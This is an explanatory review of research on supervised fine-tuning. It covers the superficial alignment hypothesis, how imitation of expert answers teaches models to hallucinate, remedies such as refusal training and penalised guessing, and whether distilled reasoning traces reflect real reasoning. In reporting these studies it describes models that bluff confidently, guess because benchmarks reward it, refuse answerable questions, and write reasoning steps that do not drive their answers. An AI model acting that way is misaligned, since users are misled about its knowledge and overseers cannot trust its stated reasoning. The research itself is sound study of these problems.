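Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced ratings with benchmarks. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following, or questions that require chaining two facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

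`P ∝ D^(1/b)`

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This growth can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the pattern held over the range they tested.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had stopped falling by about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors were still falling at 1,000 examples and fell again with the full training set. A small set of examples is clearly not enough for tasks like these. The finding doesn't quite prove that SFT taught the models to reason, because they may already have had the ability and needed many examples to use it reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues also allow for this possibility.

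In their most telling experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers using the instructions from the LIMA study.

| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics: preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
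| Two-step questions: correct | 21% | 36% |
| Two-step questions: preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the rater overwhelmingly preferred a model that was right less than a third as often as the task-trained model. The task-trained model wrote in the terse format of its training set, which may have counted against it. On the two-step questions, the rater preferred the more accurate model, so preference ratings do not always mislead. But they can hide a large gap in competence, and LIMA's 43% came from the same kind of rating.

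Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether all knowledge has to come from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended and wrote two questions about each. One was about the event itself, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a copy they had first tuned on 2,700 older questions, most of them single-step, to practise this kind of reasoning.

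| Correct out of 100 | No new information | After SFT on the events | Event given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, base model | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Direct questions, tuned copy | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Two-step questions, base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Two-step questions, tuned copy | 27 | 55 | 71 |

SFT can evidently teach facts. The scores on the direct questions overstate how well it does this, because the models had trained on those same questions, but the two-step scores also rose.

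The tuned copy's advantage is harder to interpret. Even with the event, and therefore the answer, in the prompt, the base model answered only 49 direct questions. It seems to have lacked the habit of answering more than any knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts. But when both models had trained on the direct questions and also had the event in the prompt, the base model got 51 two-step questions right and the tuned copy got 71. A missing habit of answering is a less likely explanation for this gap, so the practice probably did improve the copy's use of new facts.

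### Isolating the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the gain from later training is superficial. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, f(x). The output layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything except the output layer of a base model and added an adjustment to it:

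`scores = (W_base + ΔW) · f_base(x)`

They trained ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the chat model. They left the layers that relate one token to another unchanged, so they counted whatever ΔW achieved as superficial and the remaining gap to the chat model as deeper learning. The table gives their results for Llama 2. TruthfulQA tests models with questions that invite common misconceptions.

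| | Base model | With URIAL prompt | With new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 17.7% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 41% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 50% | 55% | 71% |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. It recovered all of the improvement in safety, perhaps because a refusal depends heavily on its first few words. Base models given the URIAL prompt, which had done well in ratings, still scored well below the chat models in mathematics.

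In one problem from the study, the new output layer improved the base model's working but not enough to reach the right answer. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the cost of each purchase as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

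The step-by-step layout is a stylistic change, but it improved this answer because it led the model to work out each cost before adding. Some of the improvement in mathematics therefore comes from a change of style that made answers more accurate. The remaining error depended on one digit. The chat model wrote a 6 where the base model, at the same position in the chat model's answer, would have written an 8. A token-shift count would give this position the same weight as a shift to "Thank".

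### The length of the shortest program

The output layer is a debatable boundary between superficial changes and deeper ones. It holds about 131 million parameters in a 7B Llama 2 model, so retraining it isn't a small change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure how much information someone must add to a model before it can do a task.

They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, the probability p of each input, and a rule S that scores each output. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

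`score_T(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], with x drawn from p`

The complexity of the task at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches this score:

`C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }`

Now suppose the program can use a model's weights θ without their adding to its length. Writing P_θ for such a program gives the conditional complexity:

`C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }`

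Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would have to contain a great deal of English, common sense and arithmetic. With a strong model, it might be a short prompt. The difference in length between the shortest programs with and without the model is the information the model holds about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many complex and useful tasks, C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that reaches performance δ on task T using model θ, is small even when δ is high.

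A small number of bits can still carry new knowledge. A random digit takes about 3.3 bits, so 4,358 bits could hold about 1,300 digits, and a two-digit dose takes fewer than seven bits. If the task is to recite a table of random numbers the model has never seen, pretraining cannot make the program shorter than the table. A model could therefore need very few bits for arithmetic, which it has learned from billions of documents, but enough to store every digit of a new drug's dosing table.

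No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their lengths. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained a ready-made LoRA add-on. In measuring length, the researchers counted the script that runs the model but not the standard software it calls.

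They kept the stored text short by compressing it with the model itself, so text that the model already expects takes almost no space. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits, which is the SFT loss again, measured in bits. In the dosage example, the nine phrasing tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, take 18 bits in total, and the "40", with a probability of 0.05, takes 4.3.

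The programs were very short. The one that gave Olmo 3 32B its best result on school mathematics, 78.4%, was 151 kilobytes, and the model is roughly 400,000 times as large. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the BLEU score of Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4. If the 4,358-bit program for mathematics used a prompt, as most of the shortest programs did, the script took up 3,704 of its bits and the prompt only about 650.

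### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on school mathematics, whatever program they gave it. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, levelled off at 58.4% only when the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training (the developers' SFT and later stages), SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved either model's score.

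The lengths are only upper bounds on the true complexity. A 151-kilobyte program proves that the task needs no more than that, but a shorter one may exist. Upper bounds are enough to support the hypothesis, which requires only that short programs exist, but they are weaker evidence that pretrained models need long ones.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure, for example, may be a large overestimate. SmolLM3's 3 billion weights take up about that much space at 16 bits each, so the program with the best score apparently stored every retrained weight. But the data used to retrain them compresses to about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should reach the same score and be less than a thousandth as long.

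Another problem with the comparison is that the developers of both models included training data for these benchmarks in post-training. SmolLM3's post-training data came to 37.5 billion tokens, including synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set. Teaching the models to solve such problems would shorten the program they need just as much as bringing out a hidden ability would, so the drop in program length alone can't show which one happened. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could explain part of the effect, and they ran two further tasks to separate the two explanations.

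### Which objections the definition answers

The definition is a good answer to the objection that a few examples do not saturate performance. It includes a target score δ, so the hypothesis requires only that a short program reach a high score, not the highest possible one. Olmo 3 32B can reach 78.4% with 151 kilobytes and still have room to improve with far more training. The power law that Raghavendra and colleagues report is compatible with this.

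However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a maximum program length or a minimum score, because they see no principled way to choose them. Without such limits, it is hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis. A developer who needs 95% accuracy also learns little from knowing that a short program can reach 72%.

They also have a good answer to the argument that mathematics must require more than superficial learning because retraining the output layer recovers only part of the gain. On Olmo 3 7B, this method gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. A small change elsewhere in the model can recover more of the gain, so a task may need little new information even when retraining the output layer falls short. But Chen and colleagues also asked whether later training changes how a model processes a problem, and counting bits doesn't settle that.

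The definition also can't be used to determine whether a particular fine-tuned model is competent. Even if a short program exists, ordinary SFT may not find it, and each measurement covers only one task. The 2023 imitation models were trained on far more text than such programs contain, yet their mathematics scores did not change.

### Looking inside the model

To find out whether fine-tuning taught a model something or only brought it out, researchers can check whether the base model already contained the information. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread* with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. One test used statements that a city is not in a given country. Laubrock compared how well the probes and the models' own answers separated true statements from false ones. The measure, d′, is 0 when there is no separation and negative when false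 statements rank above true ones. Its maximum here is 4.54.

| | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with "not", OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Statements with "not", Apertus 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Diverse facts, OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Diverse facts, Apertus 8B | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

Both base models held enough information to classify every negated statement correctly, yet their answers were poor or even reversed until SFT fixed them. SFT changed little on the diverse facts, where the models were limited by what they knew. This pattern is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but the improvement on negated statements is also a large gain in competence. However, two other base models already judged the negated statements perfectly, and one of them got slightly worse after SFT.

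The change went beyond the output, though. When Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 of 32. In OLMo 2, Laubrock also copied only the tuned model's internal states for the statement into the base model at layer 12, which produced about 82% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 processes a negated statement. In Apertus, the same procedure produced at most 23% of the improvement.

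How much fine-tuning changes a layer is a poor guide to how much tuning that layer helps. Zhao and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the final layers most and leaves the middle layers fairly stable, but they got their best mathematics results by tuning only the middle layers.

SFT can also teach a model to base its answers on the wrong information. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text, using 2,000 correctly labelled news items. The model's d′, a measure of how well it told the two apart (0 is chance), was 2.18 on newspaper articles from a different source, compared with −0.06 after training on random labels. On textbook summaries it was 1.39, compared with 0.03. On short chat messages, however, it was −0.58, compared with −0.21, which is worse than guessing. Probes could still tell human chats from AI ones about as well as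 before the training. The model was basing its answers on cues that mark AI-written news but point to the wrong answer in chat messages.

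## How imitation trains a model to answer beyond its knowledge

The imitation models of 2023 wrote confidently about things they did not know, and an earlier argument about behaviour cloning may explain why. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a system to repeat what an expert did. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, pointed out that the expert may know more than the system. The system then copies the expert's confidence without the knowledge that justified it.

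### The behaviour-cloning argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Whoever writes the example answers knows some facts that the student model doesn't.
2. SFT makes the example answer more probable whether or not the student has any basis for it.
3. From such an example, the student can memorise the fact, or it can learn a general habit of giving definite answers to questions of that kind.
4. If it learns the habit, it will also give definite answers to new questions when it should say that it doesn't know.

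Gao expressed the problem as a formula. Let h be the fact that the expert has and the student lacks, and let x be the answer:

`P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)`

The sum runs over the possible values of h. To imitate the expert, the student has to weight each value by how likely it seems. Producing an answer from this mixture amounts to picking one value at random, according to the weights, and writing as if it were known. A student that spreads its weight across 20, 40 and 80 mg will name one of them in the expert's assured wording. Its probabilities may be reasonable, but the reader sees a single answer with no sign that it was a guess. Gao considered the lack of any sign the worst part of the problem, because developers get no warning about information they forgot to supply.

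In a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied the argument to chatbots. He described a model's knowledge as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to use them. If the model already knows the genre of Star Wars, training it on a question about the genre teaches it to report what it knows. But if it doesn't know the title of the Han Solo spin-off, training it on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer without knowing. Even accurate training data can therefore teach a model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often.

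Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limited the argument to questions a model must answer from memory, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg also wrote that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong because logic alone can't determine how often a model learns the habit instead of the fact.

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found that SFT models hallucinated less than both base models and models with preference training. But that comparison counted invented details in tasks such as summarisation, which the argument doesn't cover. The effect of preference training on hallucination is still unsettled, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

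Imitation also does harm when a model knows an answer that its training data lacks. A student that copies ChatGPT may decline a question it could have answered, because ChatGPT declined it. Schulman thought that training on wrong answers could teach a model to withhold what it knows. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024) similarly found that models fine-tuned on false answers gave false answers even when they knew the right ones.

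### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a demonstrator knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other ten. The student knows only 50 of those 90 answers, and its guesses are always wrong. To match the examples to the student's knowledge, a developer replaces the other 40 answers with "I don't know".

| Training and behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right among answers given |
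|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the demonstrator, declines the same ten questions | 50 | 40 | 10 | 56% |
| Copies the demonstrator, declines ten at random | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% |
| Matched examples, cannot tell what it knows | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Matched examples, can tell 80% of the time | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Matched examples, can always tell | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

A student that copies the demonstrator answers 90 questions in the same confident tone and, barring lucky guesses, gets at least 40 of them wrong. It gets only 40 wrong if it can recognise the ten questions the demonstrator declines, perhaps because they are all about the future. If it declines ten at random instead, five of them are questions it could have answered correctly.

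Matching the examples cuts the number of answers the student gives from 90 to 50. But if the student cannot tell what it knows, the remaining answers are no more reliable than before. The remedy therefore depends on whether a model has a usable internal signal of what it doesn't know. Schulman thought models do, at least for simple questions.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model 170 times and called the fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets with different proportions of unknown facts.

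The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm. With longer training, it memorised them and its accuracy on new questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

`accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U`

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from training, but by less. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the base model had reliably answered correctly.

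Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to answer without any basis in what it knew. However, accuracy would also fall if the new facts had damaged the old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no prior knowledge of either kind and learned both completely, so a general habit of answering without any basis should have lowered accuracy on real places equally in both cases. But after a million new facts, accuracy had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than four with the codes.

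Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the damage to interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so training it to place Bergadena in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. This weakens the 2024 results as evidence for behaviour cloning but doesn't refute the argument, which is about questions the model could never answer. The experiment measured the loss of facts that the model once knew. A model could also have learned to guess only about names that look like cities.

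Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-choice exam questions, selected so that the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. It had learned a default response to unfamiliar questions, which Kang and colleagues call an "intelligent 'blind guess'" because it is the single response that gives the lowest loss across all the unfamiliar examples.

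They then trained three models on trivia questions. The first, trained only on true answers, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers spread across the training set regardless of familiarity, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. The base model therefore had a usable signal of which questions were unfamiliar, and fine-tuning determined how the model responded to that signal.

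### Phrases borrowed from the training examples

A model can also fill gaps with material from its fine-tuning data. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality and helpfulness than models fully tuned on 52,000 or 326,000. Using more data with LoRA made little difference. In a medical test with 216 prompts, a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 general examples beat one fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples. GPT-4 gave the scores, so the medical result does not show that doctors would have preferred those answers.

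A token-shift analysis suggested that LoRA mostly changed how sentences began, while full fine-tuning changed words throughout the answer. Four experts then marked phrases that were false or unhelpful, and about 72% of these appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data. Since common phrases could match by chance, the experts also read the matching examples and judged whether the model had borrowed from them. They saw a link for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully tuned models and 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. One model, asked about the largest and shortest words in English, had apparently borrowed from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. These judgements are weaker evidence than retraining without the suspect examples would be, but borrowing from similar concepts is what interference would produce.

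The style of the training answers also contributed to the errors. After full fine-tuning on LIMA's long forum answers, a model often began correctly and then invented details to extend the answer. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, the resulting model scored higher for factuality and helpfulness but lower for depth. Long example answers train a model to supply many facts, whether or not it has learned them.

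LoRA is not a dependable safeguard. Kaplan and colleagues tested it at several sizes on data with new facts, and the models still forgot old facts almost as badly as with full fine-tuning. LoRA may have protected the models in the 2024 study mainly because those models learned little from the data. Ghosh and colleagues tested only general-purpose and medical instruction data, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning for a particular task may add real skill.

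### Matching the examples to the model

Gekhman and colleagues tried the remedy from the worked example. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers about those facts with "I don't know".

| Share of all test questions | Original answers | Unknown facts relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43% | 36% |
| Wrong | 57% | 22% |
| Declined | 0% | 41% |

The share of questions the model answered correctly fell by seven percentage points, while the share it answered wrongly fell by 35. Its answers also no longer became less accurate with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 developers also aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the models knew from pretraining.

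Long answers are harder to match to a model's knowledge because a single paragraph can mix known and unknown facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, developed a method that checks each claim separately. A separate model splits each example answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. If it cannot recall a claim consistently, the separate model rewrites the example answer without that claim, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains.

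To test the cause directly, one experiment trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same prompts and varied only which claims stayed in the answers. Each training set had 302 refusals. The copies then wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the biographies with Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
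|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three copies were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This strongly supports the behaviour-cloning argument, although the result comes from one model and the training answers also differed somewhat in their number of claims. Lowering the share of known claims from 50% to zero made little further difference, so a developer who removes only some of the unknown claims may gain very little.

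The remedy also removes a lot of correct information. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same conversations, the full method cut unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also cut supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561. On another test, half the questions mentioned something that does not exist, and the model distinguished these from answerable questions only roughly. It correctly refused 79% of them, up from 51%, but its precision and recall imply that it also refused about 47% of the questions that did have answers, up from 24%.

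Kaplan and colleagues reduce interference without requiring refusals. They first tune the model briefly on familiar facts and save a copy. In further training, they penalise the model when its next-token probabilities drift from those of the copy. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to two, while the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. On ordinary instruction data, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. However, the method doesn't teach a model to indicate when it hasn't learned a fact.

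### Penalising wrong answers

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg all saw RL as a solution because it can penalise false answers. Whether a model learns to decline depends on the reward for each outcome. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random choice among four options scores −1.75 on average. When declining scored 0, the model learned to decline those questions. With those rewards, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right.

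*TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, expressing uncertainty twice and answering wrongly six times. A reward that counts only correct answers gives all eight attempts zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, and scores measured against the group's average as before, each expression of uncertainty scores about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6.

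RL can't reward a refusal that the model never produces, so Goldberg suggested first teaching the model some refusals with SFT. The developer also has to decide how much to reward refusals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. For long answers, the reward usually has to come from another model, which can be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. When Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on unfamiliar examples that were all correct, it rated unfamiliar false answers as correct too.

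Developers also have a reason not to penalise guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, declining never scores better than guessing. In the worked example, the student that bluffs and the student that always declines when it should would both score 50, and one lucky guess would put the bluffer ahead. A developer who trains models to do well on these benchmarks will therefore favour guessing, however readers respond to an "I don't know".

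Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability c of being right can then expect this score:

`c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t)`

The score is above zero exactly when the model's confidence c exceeds the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer subtracts one point. The bluffing student's score drops to 10, while the student that declines correctly keeps its 50.

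Kalai and colleagues also show that some hallucination starts before fine-tuning. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Matching the fine-tuning examples to what the model knows would not remove these errors, but it could teach the model to decline more of the questions.

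Training after SFT seems to help. Becker and colleagues compared the published versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive training stages. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after RL with verifiable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229 over the same stages. Their own matched SFT of the same base model reached 47.3%, with 120 refusals.

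Models still rarely signal when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time. Some questions left out what they were referring to, so a model had to ask or assume something. Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 stated the assumption or mentioned the missing information. Gao described this kind of silent guess, but *Wrong with Confidence* doesn't establish which stage of training causes it.

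## Copying the written steps of reasoning

When a student model scores higher in mathematics after training on a teacher model's reasoning traces, it may have learned to work through problems, or only to write text that looks like reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can look right even though the steps have no effect on its answer. Researchers can test for this by changing or removing steps and checking whether the answer changes. Altering the reasoning in the training data and seeing what the model then learns is often easier, but less direct. Even if the steps lead to correct answers on familiar problems, the model may not have learned a method that works on new ones, so researchers also need to test it on problems unlike its training examples.

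In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that a model imitating the process of "thinking out loud" can be reasoning, because it builds on its own intermediate results and can correct them. They accept that this kind of reasoning is brittle, since the model lacks common sense and experience of the world. If they are right, whether a student model is reasoning depends on what its steps do, even if it copied them from a teacher model.

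### Traces that belong to another problem

Ordinary prose is hard to check step by step, because a vague sentence can often pass as correct. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by using mazes. They trained small models from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each paired with a path to the goal and a log from the search algorithm A*. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

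`f = g + h`

where g is the distance travelled so far and h estimates the distance left. A program can replay a model's log and reject it at the first illegal step, such as one that enters a wall.

The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with a well-formed log of a search through a different maze.

| Training examples | Familiar type of maze: solved | Valid traces among solved | Cave-like mazes: solved |
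|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Path and matching trace | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Path and another maze's trace | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The unrelated traces helped as much as the matching ones, although they contained no information about the maze being solved. A large gain from training on traces therefore does not show that the model uses the method in them. It is unclear why unrelated traces help. Writing a long text may give a model more computation before it commits to a path, whatever the text is about. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

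The model trained on matching traces usually wrote valid ones for familiar mazes, but not for harder ones. A separate test included mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. Accuracy fell from 67.8% on mazes of the trained difficulty to 16.2% on the hardest, and the share of correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the same pattern for school mathematics. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. Valid traces on familiar problems are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on harder ones.

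Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces more valid. In a model trained on another type of maze, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended on the solution, not the steps.

The models were small and the task was artificial, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model. Their check is also strict, because one illegal step makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid even if the rest was useful.

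### Which parts of a trace matter in training

Li and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model learned almost as well from traces with wrong final answers as from correct ones. They also damaged correct traces in several ways. Each version of the training set had 4,618 examples, and the scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
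| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

They conclude that a model learns from the structure of a trace, and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The results support this only up to a point. Replacing every digit in the traces ruined the model's performance, probably because it learned to write random digits in its own answers. The model could tolerate many errors because it could already do arithmetic and did not have to learn it from the examples. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps.

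Training on some of the damaged traces taught the model the style of reasoning without the competence. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the model used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, yet its average score fell to 53.5%. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. But removing all the sentences with such words from correct traces lowered the score by only 3.3 points.

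A student model's use of its teacher's wording is weak evidence that it has learned to check its work. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model used logical connectives and human-sounding expressions much as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, did. The paper suggests that the teacher's style is more effective. That may be true, but similar word counts can't establish it.

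Steps from other problems harmed this model, whereas whole traces from other mazes helped the maze models. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. The maze models started from random weights, while the 32-billion-parameter model could already solve more than half of the problems, so training could make it worse. Li and colleagues also combined steps from many different problems, so a trace could mention a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", but each swapped maze trace was internally consistent.

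Students seem to learn something about which steps matter. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, studied "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace and its answer. They identified likely anchors by how much attention the model gave each sentence when it processed later ones. On mathematics traces, the correlation between the teacher's and student's rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. The average overlap between their top five sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41, where 1 would mean the same five. But most of this agreement existed before the student was trained on the teacher's traces. Attention also doesn't prove influence, because a model can attend to a sentence without its answer depending on it. Somewhat stronger evidence is that students learned less when Hartman and colleagues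 removed anchors from the training traces.

### Trace length and human response times

Another possible sign of reasoning is that a model writes more when a problem is harder. Earlier work found that models trained with RL write longer traces on problems that take people longer, though other researchers dispute that the length reflects real computation. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation preserves this link between length and difficulty in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first half of the title is a Chinese saying about a person who copies the way people walk in another city and forgets their own way of walking.

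They compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher), the related model DeepSeek-V3, six students distilled from R1, and the six instruction-tuned models corresponding to those students. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to everyday judgements about causes. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of the time people took on the same problems.

| | Teacher | Students before distillation | Students after distillation |
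|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with human response time | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Average accuracy | 97.2% | 85.7% | 90.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the teacher's wordiness but not its ability to judge when a problem needs more work. The correlation did fall, but average accuracy rose for all six students, and the largest gain was on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%. The lower correlation therefore shows that the students spread their effort less like people do, not that they became worse at reasoning. This difference may waste computation, and it makes trace length a worse guide to difficulty.

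The study also reports that distillation made the students' output about 2.44 times as long "regardless of problem complexity". This figure comes from dividing each model's average length by its accuracy and fitting a line through six pairs of values, one for each student and its earlier version. Six pairs of averages can't show what happened on individual problems. The fixed multiplier also conflicts with the main result. If C is the length of a trace before distillation, then

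`log(2.44 · C) = log(2.44) + log(C)`

Some traces must have grown much more than others, because the correlation would have stayed at 0.53 if every trace had become exactly 2.44 times as long. Hu and colleagues also measured the two lengths slightly differently, counting the whole response before distillation but only the reasoning section after it.

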